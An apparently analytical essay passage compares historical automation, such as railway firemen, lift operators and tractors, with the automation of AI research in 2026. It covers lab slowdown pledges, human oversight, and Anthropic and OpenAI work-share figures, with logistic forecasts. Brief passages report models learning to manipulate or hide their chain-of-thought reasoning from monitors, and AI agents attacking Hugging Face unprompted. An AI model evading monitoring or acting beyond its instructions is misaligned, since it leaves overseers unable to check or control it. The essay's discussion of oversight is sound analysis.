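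The union argued that firemen watched the left side of the track, checked the engines while the train was moving and could stop the train if the engineer collapsed. The railways answered that a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train and could do these things too. A presidential commission largely sided with the railways in 1962. It recommended removing firemen from freight and yard diesels, but not from passenger trains.

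The unions refused, and in August 1963 Congress prevented a national strike by imposing binding arbitration, which it had never done in peacetime. That November the arbitrators let the railways abolish up to 90% of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Railways could dismiss firemen with less than two years' service if they paid severance. Those with two to ten years could stay until the railway offered them a comparable job, and those with more than ten years could stay until they retired or were promoted.

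About 18,000 jobs had gone by the time the award expired in 1966. The dispute then resumed, and a 1972 agreement kept the job mainly as training for future engineers. In 1985 the union accepted that the remaining jobs would end as the firemen in them left. By then the job had lasted nearly half a century after the agreement to put firemen on diesels. Ending the job through attrition was easier to accept because the longest-serving firemen lost little and the people who would have taken the jobs later had no vote.

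### Lift operators

Push-button lifts were running in private houses and small apartment buildings by the 1890s, but office towers kept their operators for another half century. Some of this delay was due to missing technology rather than slow adoption. Operators stopped the car level with the floor, worked the doors and answered passengers' questions, while a dispatcher in the lobby decided when each car should leave. A simple push-button lift could not coordinate a bank of cars during the morning rush. In 1950, Otis, the largest lift manufacturer, equipped a Dallas office building with an automatic system that could.

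Passengers also distrusted lifts without operators. Manufacturers responded by adding emergency telephones, stop buttons and doors that reopened when they touched someone, and by advertising to reassure the public.

Strikes gave building owners another reason to switch to automatic lifts. In September 1945, about 15,000 lift operators and other building workers in New York walked out for several days and kept roughly 1.5 million people from their work. Suppose an operator costs a building $5,500 a year and an automatic lift costs $6,000, so the owner keeps the operator. A one-in-ten chance each year of a strike that costs the owner $10,000 per lift would raise the operator's expected cost to $6,500, making the automatic lift cheaper. Workers who can strike may therefore win better terms this year but also bring the crossover closer.

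The United States had roughly 90,000 lift operators in 1950 and fewer than half as many by 1970. James Bessen examined about 270 occupations in the 1950 census and found that only one, lift operator, had since disappeared mainly because of automation.

### The power to refuse and the cost of keeping people

Locomotive firemen kept their jobs longer after their main task disappeared than lift operators did, because their union could stop trains across the country. That power also led Congress to intervene, since it could not let the trains stop. Lift operators could shut down a city's offices for a week, but they had no national agreement, and owners could convert to automatic lifts one building at a time.

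The 1937 agreement covered the major railways together, so none of them could undercut another by dropping its firemen. It did not cover trucks, and the railways' share of American intercity freight fell from 56% in 1950 to 44% in 1960. Firemen's pay was a small part of the reason for the decline, but it became harder to defend as the railways lost traffic.

AI researchers have no such agreement. Their power to refuse comes from being hard to replace, and it shrinks with every task agents learn. In July 2026 some of them used that power to ask for rules. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fist and Khan, the statement later passed 1,300 signatures, and OpenAI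 and Anthropic posted messages of support from their official accounts.

The costs and benefits of keeping people also fall differently in AI research. A railway paid for its fireman, and the fireman got most of the benefit. A laboratory that keeps people in charge of its research loses time, while much of the benefit, a lower risk of disaster, goes to people outside the company. Left to itself, a laboratory will probably choose less human oversight than the public would want.

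In the long run, whether people keep their jobs depends mostly on whether they still do something useful. Firemen lost their case for staying on freight trains once the commission accepted that someone else in the cab could do what remained of their job. They stayed longer on passenger trains, where a second person keeping watch seemed worth paying for. Human overseers of AI have a stronger case than either group of firemen, as long as they catch mistakes that an agent checking another agent would miss.

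### What the companies have committed to

In September 2026 OpenAI promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI itself judges when a risk is unacceptable, so outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had broken this promise. OpenAI also said it would keep publishing its progress toward recursive self-improvement.

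Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further the same day in *An Alien Mind*, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common, and wanted mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, but gave no dates or thresholds. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found the essay somewhat contradictory, because its strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against other AI. A company could use that argument to justify an exception to almost any limit.

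Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace that month too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the reasons given are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The essay proposes three steps:

- outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's,
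- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries,
- coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The other two depend on rivals and governments.

By the end of November, Anthropic had added two limits of its own. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, and that it has delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic said it had used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that over 100 staff were moving to safety work.

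Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a laboratory produces a new model every 120 days and does nothing during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by 50% to 75%. The real effect is smaller, since the previous model can keep working in the meantime. But a fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. However quickly the work went, at most 26 models a year could each help build the next with a 14-day wait, and at most four with a 90-day wait.

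In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan set out the principle that there should be no recursive self-improvement without human oversight. This is stronger than a waiting period, but it leaves open how much people must understand or control for their oversight to count. The waiting period is easier to check, but it only gives people time and does not reserve any task for them.

### OpenAI's restrictions on one class of models

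When a limit covers only some models, increased work on others can offset much of the reduction. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise for other classes offset about 85% of that decline.

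These percentages imply that Astra-class models accounted for about a quarter of the chips in this kind of work before the restriction and about a ninth afterward. The total computing OpenAI used for these experiments fell by only about 2%.

The restriction may still have worked, because OpenAI wanted to secure Astra, not to slow all its research. How much the research slowed depends on how well other models can stand in for Astra. For every 100 units of computing lost on Astra, 85 moved to other models. If an experiment on another model teaches researchers 60% as much, those 85 units replace only 51, and about half the research value is lost. If it teaches them just as much, 15% is lost. The data cover a single week, and most Astra-class experiments in the weeks just before it tested safety and security improvements, so some of the reduction may have been in safety work.

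Railways responded to a partial limit in a similar way. In 1940 General Electric started selling a 44-ton diesel that was just light enough to run without a fireman. A rule that requires human researchers for one class of models, or for training runs above a certain size, would encourage laboratories to do more of their work just outside the rule's scope. A limit on total computing would be harder to avoid. OpenAI suggests discussing how best to use the computing that new controls free up. A rule could, for instance, reserve it for safety research.

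The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this shift happened inside a company that wanted its restriction to work. A rival that wanted to keep its pace would presumably look harder for ways around such a restriction.

### Competition and common limits

Many critics doubt that voluntary limits can last. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI may soon have to slow down, but that no laboratory can risk doing so alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether an industry racing for customers and investors should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race. In November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused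 the company of making the danger worse. The Straits Times links the length of the 14-day wait to pressure from investors, which gives these critics some support.

A simple game with made-up payoffs shows the problem. Two laboratories each choose to pace their work or race, and the table gives the first laboratory's payoffs.

| First laboratory | If the second paces | If the second races |
|---|---:|---:|
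| Paces | 12 | 5 |
| Races | 15 | 10 |

Both laboratories would be better off pacing together than racing together, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose both accept a limit, with a penalty of 8 for breaking it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the average penalty for racing is 4. This reduces the payoff from racing against a laboratory that paces from 15 to 11, so neither gains by breaking the limit first. If inspectors catch only one violation in five, that payoff is 13.4 and the agreement fails.

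Even with good inspectors, a lab that expects its rival to race should race too, because a payoff of 6 is still better than 5. The expected penalty would have to exceed 5 to change that. Outside verification therefore has to reassure each lab about its rivals as well as punish cheating.

Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide this, and he compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR has begun such work at Anthropic. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry. Amodei also asks for legislation, including speed limits on self-improvement. Companies may need such a law even if they all agree, because some forms of coordination between them are, he warns, legally difficult. OpenAI had already argued in June that democratic governments, not companies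 acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The railways' national agreement suggests that a common rule can last for decades even if each company would prefer to drop it. But competition from trucks gives reason to doubt that the rule would last if an equally capable competitor weren't bound by it. For American laboratories, that competitor would most likely be foreign, which is why Amodei's third step matters so much and is much harder than the first.

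### Deciding and approving

A rule that requires a person's involvement can still leave that person with nothing to decide. A person *decides* if the outcome depends on their own judgment of the alternatives, and only *approves* if anyone else willing to sign would have produced the same outcome.

A reviewer who decides which changes to accept can look identical in a company's records to one who only signs off on them. Suppose two reviewers with the same title each see 100 changes a day and reject two. The laboratory then secretly adds 20 changes with known flaws. One reviewer catches 15 and the other catches one, so only the first is deciding anything.

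Deciding on a request takes much longer than signing it. If a laboratory has 60 requests a day and each needs half an hour of thought, people spend 30 hours on them. If they glance at each for three minutes, they spend three hours. A rule that requires only a human signature allows both, so competition pushes a laboratory toward the quick glance. The approver is then in the fireman's position, cheap enough to keep for a while but easy to remove, because nothing changes when they leave.

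A reviewer needs independent evidence as well as time. Pachocki writes that OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working, but that this method is becoming less dependable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out. One employee told Anthropic that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Such a person still has the authority to refuse an agent's next proposal but may have no good grounds for doing so.

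Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the laboratories are heading this way, and that people will eventually only read experimental results and review reports. The head of any large research group also works mostly from reports, but can usually question the people who wrote them, ask another team to repeat the experiment, and stop a project without having to prove that it is unsafe. A human overseer of AI research would need the same powers to do more than approve reports.

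Narayanan is more hopeful and welcomes the remaining human bottleneck. On this view, people don't have to take part in every task, as long as they can intervene at enough points in the process and companies invest in human understanding. This arrangement could fail if AI closed the loop completely, so Narayanan thinks regulation should target closed loops rather than the amount of computing a company uses. Regulators would then need a way to recognize a closed loop. Embedded evaluators could plant flawed proposals and see whether anyone stops them, since counting the people who sign off on each step would not be enough.

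## How much AI research work has moved to machines

How close AI development is to running without people depends partly on how much of the work people still do. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this in 2026, and METR examined Anthropic's internal data. The figures are hard to compare because some measure human working time, others measure code or hours of running time, and METR's main estimate is of the speed of progress.

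### Anthropic's index of AI-led work

Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. These figures count only work that Claude led, so they exclude work that a researcher closely directs, even if Claude does large parts of it.

The index weights work by human working time so that easy, frequent tasks don't dominate the result. In a month, a team might answer 1,000 quick questions, at three minutes each, and spend 150 hours designing one large experiment. If AI takes over the questions, it leads 99.9% of the team's tasks, but those tasks account for only 25% of the team's working time.

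A cutoff between levels can make gradual progress look sudden. A task just below the cutoff isn't counted until Claude needs slightly less direction, and then it counts in full. Claude was probably already doing a good part of the work that crossed the cutoff between February and August. For the same reason, the other 74% is not work that people do without AI.

Claude rates how much of each kind of work AI does, and it might overrate its own contribution or miss how much a researcher's hints helped. If the true share were 20%, and Claude wrongly counted one-thirteenth of the remaining work as AI-led, the index would read 26%. The February figure of less than 1% is some reassurance, since a rater that used the top label freely would have produced a higher one. But far more work now falls near the threshold for that label, where mistakes are easier to make. Anthropic could check Claude's ratings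 by having people rate a sample of the same work.

### Code and staff estimates

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic says many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, though not everyone there agrees.

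Engineers could be writing more code than they used to even if Claude writes 80% of the total. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so if Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, people wrote about 1.6 times as much as they did in 2024. They would be writing less than in 2024 only if Claude's share exceeded 87.5%. The share may well be that high, since Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing instead of typing.

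Claude wrote at least 6.4 times as much code as people used to write, so most of its code must also be additional rather than a replacement for theirs. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were valuable, but they replaced no human work, because Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to the job.

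Asking staff to estimate their output, instead of measuring code, is meant to avoid this problem. The March 2026 poll in which the median respondent reported a fourfold gain covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway. That should exclude most of the work people did only because they had AI, but respondents had to imagine months of research without it. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. The March poll had 130 respondents, but they also had to judge their own speed, which is just as difficult in a larger sample.

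More recent estimates are much higher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. The rise from four to twelve may reflect better models, but the figures are not directly comparable because the first comes from a poll and the second from informal reports.

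### Running time at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how long its agents run. Before June 2026, they ran for less total time than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 *agent-workdays*, or eight-hour blocks of running time, for every workday of human labor. In October, OpenAI counted 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

These ratios are less dramatic than they sound because one agent running around the clock produces three agent-workdays a day. The August figure is equivalent to about one agent running continuously for each person at work, and the October figure to about two.

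The August figure measures how long agents ran, not how much work they did, though *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as agents doing three days' work for every one by a researcher. Eight hours spent on a dead end add as much to the total as eight hours spent solving a hard problem. A newer agent that finishes the same job in half the time adds only half as much, so improvement can lower the figure. The median researcher's spending on agents roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, while total running time rose by about 84%. A median and a total can move differently, but the gap suggests that an hour of agent time is not a stable unit.

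OpenAI also defines the human side of the ratio broadly, counting everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure. Its agent figures cover most but not all internal use.

### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's list, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

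OpenAI measured this output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens are a poor measure of planning. An agent that writes a 400-token plan and then 200,000 tokens of code has used only 0.2% of its output for planning, even if the plan determined all of the code. Data on coding agents might also miss any planning advice that researchers get from ordinary chatbots. The small share of tokens used for planning fits OpenAI's account that people still set the priorities, but it is weak evidence by itself.

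Longer tasks still need people, who intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't measure how much work people did.

The decline of the internal help channels is better evidence of replacement, because it measures what people do rather than what machines produce. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people, and attendance also fell at several teams' office hours. As with the new hires' questions at Anthropic, people now do less of this work for each other. The hours spent answering questions may have fallen by less than the number of questions if the hardest ones still go to people.

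OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026 the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI had far more computing power by then, so agents can't be the only cause of the increase.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More activity does not necessarily mean faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure progress directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

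The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on which models and methods METR used. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that someone who saw only the public models could explain them as a single jump followed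 by progress at the old rate.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test and the ones AI helps with most. Progress on messier work could have sped up less.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

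Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR also said that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might not reach the same 80% figure.

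METR does not seem to have expected this conclusion, which is one reason to take it seriously. Mowshowitz says the team had not predicted much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It was preparing to go public, and investors might welcome rapid progress, but its safety policy attaches consequences to progress that is too rapid.

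### The August risk report

That policy, in force since July 2026, defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when capabilities improve, or the company expects them to, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from computing power or other inputs.

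Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that August that AI had significantly sped up research, but had not doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

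METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a policy that depends on which side of 2 the company falls will be hard to apply.

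### Why the figures disagree

All of these figures could be roughly right at once. The table shows a hypothetical researcher's week and how long the same work takes with AI.

| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | What AI does |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Routine code | 10 | 1 | Leads |
| Difficult code | 10 | 5 | Large pieces under close direction |
| Everything else | 20 | 14 | Assists |
| Total | 40 | 20 | |

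The laboratory could truthfully publish any of several numbers for this work. AI leads a quarter of it, measured by the time it would take without AI, and the researcher finishes all of it twice as fast. Agents might write 85% of the lines of code. If they run for 120 hours while the researcher works 40, the laboratory records three agent-workdays for every human one. If computing power matters as much as labor and has not grown, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two).

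The example also shows why the 26% in Anthropic's index does not limit the total gain from AI. By the formula for the speed limit, AI-led work alone could make research at most

1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast, and only if supervising it took no time. The calculation treats 26% as a share of the time that people would need without AI. METR's estimates imply a larger effect. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

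Assistance below the AI-led level can make up the difference. In the hypothetical week, AI-led work saves nine hours and assistance saves eleven. If assistance makes the other 74% of Anthropic's work 1.5 times as fast, the whole can run about twice as fast. Most of what AI contributed before February must also have come from assistance, because the AI-led share was then under 1% and could have sped up the whole by at most about 1%.

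Doubling the pace of AI progress may require much more than doubling the pace of research labor. Cotra divides progress into better algorithms and larger training runs. If each used to supply half of progress, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and computing power for experiments does not grow any faster, a threefold gain requires nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates that the required increase in labor is four to nine times at first and perhaps ten by now, since each further improvement is harder to find.

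A tenfold gain is difficult to reconcile with the index. Even if AI-led work took no time, researchers would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast, while still directing it closely or doing most of it themselves. A pace of 1.7 requires a smaller gain, nearly six times as much labor on the assumptions in the last paragraph or about 2.6 times as much by Greenblatt's simpler rule. Researchers would then need to do the other 74% roughly four times as fast in the first case and twice as fast in the second.

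Good assistance could plausibly make researchers twice as fast, but a fourfold speedup would mean that much of the remaining work was already close to being AI-led. Timing could explain some of the gap, since the index describes August and METR's study continued until late October, but the higher estimates of researchers' speed still deserve some doubt.

### Replacement in each phase

Machines have taken over more of the software building than any other part of AI research. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, and many staff think its code is as good as theirs. People still review the work, and the difficult parts are not yet fully automated. On complex inference code, for example, OpenAI's agents have a 25% success rate.

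Agents have also clearly taken over part of the work of running experiments and training, though people still handle unusual failures and control access. OpenAI's agents do well at checking training runs, and its researchers say the agents are especially good at troubleshooting. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little guidance, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible, which would normally have taken two or three days.

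One change in communication is that researchers ask each other for less technical help. One Anthropic employee described each favor Claude does instead as "a lost bid for human collaboration." The figures are much less informative about who writes the memos and status reports, or whether people still rely on talking to each other to make decisions.

AI has partly automated analysis. CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, and success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. But rerunning an analysis is easier than knowing whether to believe it, and Claude rarely improved on researchers' choices when they had chosen well.

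Design has also been only partly automated, and less so. Anthropic says its engineers can give Claude a goal without specifying a method. One employee said that in research, people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Agents have designed all the experiments in at least one project, but people chose the problem and the scoring method.

Machines have barely begun to replace people in deciding what to work on. Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's judgment in choosing goals, and people at OpenAI decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a model. These decisions take few working hours, so even handing all of them to machines might hardly change an index that weights tasks by the time they take.

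## From past rates to a forecast

Anthropic's index of AI-led work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and several forecasters have extended the trend into 2027. The standard method for extending such trends comes from *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971), in which Fisher and Pry found that many replacements of one technology by another follow the same curve, so the early part of a replacement might predict the rest.

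### The Fisher–Pry model

Let f be the new technology's share of the work. The model assumes that once f reaches a few percent, the new technology will eventually take over completely, and that its share grows at the rate

df/dt = bf(1 − f),

where b sets the speed. Growth is slow at first because few people use the new technology and others have little chance to learn from them. It slows again near the end because few users of the old technology remain. Solving the equation gives

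ln(f/(1 − f)) = b(t − m),

where t is the date and m is the date on which the share reaches 50%.

The ratio f/(1 − f) compares the work done in the new way with the work done in the old way. It is 1/9 when the new technology has 10% of the work and 9 when it has 90%. In the model this ratio grows by the same percentage every year, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. A takeover from 10% to 90% multiplies the ratio by 81 and takes

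ln 81 / b = 4.39 / b.

If the ratio doubles every year, for example, the takeover time is 6.3 years.

Takeover times vary widely. In the examples Fisher and Pry fitted, detergent took just under nine years to replace soap in the United States, while synthetic rubber took 58 years to replace natural rubber. Grübler (1995), in *Time for a Change*, put the replacement of horses by cars on American roads at 12 years. Transport networks took much longer to grow, at 31 years for canals, 55 for railways and 64 for surfaced roads. Even within American steelmaking, the later version of *Time for a Change* gives less than two decades for one change of process and nearly seven decades for another.

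Catalytic converters also took 12 years to spread through American cars. Grübler suggests this matches the takeover time for cars because horses and cars both have working lives of about ten to twelve years, and most owners switch when the old one wears out. Larger systems take longer because many parts have to change together.

The table lists the replacements described in earlier sections. Where the figures don't cover the whole span from 10% to 90%, it gives the nearest available measure.

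| Replacement | Crossover | Takeover time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coke for charcoal in British ironmaking | About 1750 | Under 40 years to reach 80% | Charcoal furnaces already paid for |
| Power looms for handlooms | Between 1802 and 1820 | About 22 years | Weavers accepted lower pay |
| Reapers for cradles | Mid-1850s, disputed | Unknown | Farms too small |
| Steam for sail on long bulk routes | After 1865, route by route | About 25 years | Coal took up cargo space |
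| Electric motors for factory steam engines | About 1890 in small factories | Over 25 years | Buildings designed for shafts |
| Cars for horses on roads | About 1910 | 12 years | Horses still fit for work |
| Tractors for farm horses | 1917 to the 1940s, by type of farm | A little over 30 years | Tasks that tractors couldn't do |
| Automatic telephone exchanges | About 1919 in large cities | Roughly 30 years | Little gain in small towns |
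| Automatic lifts for operators | About 1950 in large offices | Operators fell by over half in 20 years | Nervous passengers |
| Diesel locomotives without firemen | 1930s | Jobs lasted past 1985 | A union agreement |
| Claude for new hires' questions | About December 2024 | 80% fewer questions in six months | Very little |

Averaging these times would mean little because they measure different things, including cloth, engine capacity and jobs. The causes of delay are more useful because a laboratory can check which of them it faces. For example, it doesn't have to wait for furnaces to wear out, but it does have tasks that its agents can't do.

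### Forecasts from two early readings

A forecaster who trusts the model can draw the line from only two readings. The table shows how this would have worked in four cases. The dates for 90% are my calculations, and the nuclear figures are shares of American electricity.

| New technology | Early readings | Predicted date for 90% | What happened |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Power looms | 10% in 1820, 55% in 1832 | 1842 | 90% in about 1841 |
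| Tractors | 11% in 1920, 40% in 1930 | 1945 | 90% in about 1951 |
| Electric motors | 5% in 1899, 25% in 1909 | 1927 | Still 78% in 1929 |
| Nuclear power | 1.4% in 1970, 9% in 1975 | 1987 | 18% in 1987 |

The power loom forecast is very accurate, though power looms already wove more than half of the cloth by the second reading. The tractor forecast is six years too early, partly because farm wages fell sharply in the Depression and made horse work cheaper.

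Electric motors are the closest match to Anthropic's index, because their first reading is also only an upper limit and their second is almost the same as the index's. At the pace of the 1920s, motors would have reached 90% in about 1937, ten years after the predicted date. The factories that could switch most easily had done so first, and many of the rest were waiting for a new building.

Nuclear power never got far beyond a fifth of American electricity, and its share was still just under a fifth in 2024. On the line through the first two readings, it would have passed half in 1981. But construction costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities expected, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 hardened opposition. Utilities canceled dozens of planned reactors. A technology can therefore stall even after passing the few percent at which the model assumes it will replace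 the old one, and a crossover can reverse if the new technology becomes more expensive.

Nuclear plants also run best at constant output, so they need other plants to meet peaks in demand. Robinson warns in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change* that models of pure competition mislead because technologies often complement each other and develop together, as steamships did with the sailing ships that carried their coal.

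### Extending Anthropic's index

For Anthropic's index, I take the February share as 1% and the August share as 26%. The logarithm of the ratio then rises from −4.60 to −1.05, or by 0.59 a month. The takeover time is 4.39/0.59, or about 7.4 months, which is about fifty times as fast as tractors replaced farm horses. If this trend continued, Claude would have led half of Anthropic's AI research by early October 2026 and would lead 90% around February 2027.

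This is weak evidence for a date, because a straight line fits any two readings perfectly. The February figure is also an upper limit. If the true share was 0.1%, the line is steeper and reaches 90% in late November 2026, a date that has already passed.

The Fisher–Pry formula also assumes that AI can eventually lead all of the work. If the share can't rise above some ceiling K, the formula becomes

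ln(f/(K − f)) = b(t − m),

where m is now the date on which the share reaches half of K. The same two readings fit any ceiling above 26% equally well.

| Ceiling on AI-led work | August 2026 | Mid-December 2026 | Mid-February 2027 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 26% | 79% | 92% |
| 80% | 26% | 68% | 76% |
| 40% | 26% | 39% | 40% |

A reading for December would show whether growth had stopped near 40%. It would be much less useful for distinguishing an 80% ceiling from no ceiling, because those two forecasts are close enough that errors in the ratings could hide the difference. Yet the difference is large for the people involved, who would still lead a fifth of the work with an 80% ceiling but would soon lead almost none without one.

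The index depends on Claude's ratings of how much AI does, but a constant bias in them hardly affects the forecast. If the true share in August was 20%, the date for 90% moves back only about five weeks. Ratings that drifted upward over time would distort the forecast more, because they would create a trend where none existed.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives another reason to expect a rapid rise, followed by a possible stall. For more than 90% of the work in August, AI did at least large pieces under close direction. Claude led only 26%, so nearly two-thirds of the work was just one level below AI-led. A moderate improvement could make much of that work AI-led at once, much as one fall in reaper prices could lead many farms of similar size to adopt the machine.

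However, Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. A Fisher–Pry line can't start from zero, so the index provides no trend for unsupervised work. The share of AI-led work could reach 100% while a person still approved every result.

The forecast also assumes that Anthropic continues as before. Anthropic expects the figures to change if companies coordinate to slow down. It has already put off the main training of its next model until January at the earliest, which is only weeks before the line reaches 90%. Most of the rise would therefore have to come from models Anthropic already has, or from better ways of using them.

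### Which replacements enter the history books

Historical takeover times come mainly from new technologies that succeeded. Grübler notes that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of nonstarters. For example, American inventors registered over a thousand patents for devices to stop steam locomotives from throwing sparks. None of them solved the problem, which went away only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam.

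This biases estimates of whether a replacement will happen as well as how long it will take. Imagine that ten technologies each reach 5% of their market. Six go on to reach 90%, and four stall and disappear. A historian who studies only the six will find that every technology that reached 5% also reached 90%. A forecaster who applies this rule to technologies at 5% will be wrong four times in ten.

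Studies of recent technologies can also overstate the speed of replacement, because slow replacements haven't finished yet. If half of all technologies take 10 years to replace their predecessors and half take 50, a study of technologies that appeared 20 years ago will find only the fast ones among the completed cases. Replacement could then appear to have become much faster even if nothing has changed. This may explain some of the apparent speedup, although studies can correct for it by including unfinished cases.

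A sample of famous cases may also be biased in the other direction, making replacement look slower than it usually is. Economists like puzzles, and a technology that took eighty years to spread is more puzzling than one that everyone adopted in a season. Small, easy replacements happen all the time inside companies but leave few records. Nobody would have written about how new hires at Anthropic stopped asking their colleagues questions if they hadn't been asking an AI instead.

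Historians also work out crossover dates in hindsight, using prices and outcomes that people at the time didn't know. Even then, estimates of when the reaper became worth buying changed greatly with assumptions about its working life. A laboratory today doesn't know how much its agents' undetected mistakes will eventually cost, so it could be wrong about whether a crossover has happened.

### When the old technology improves

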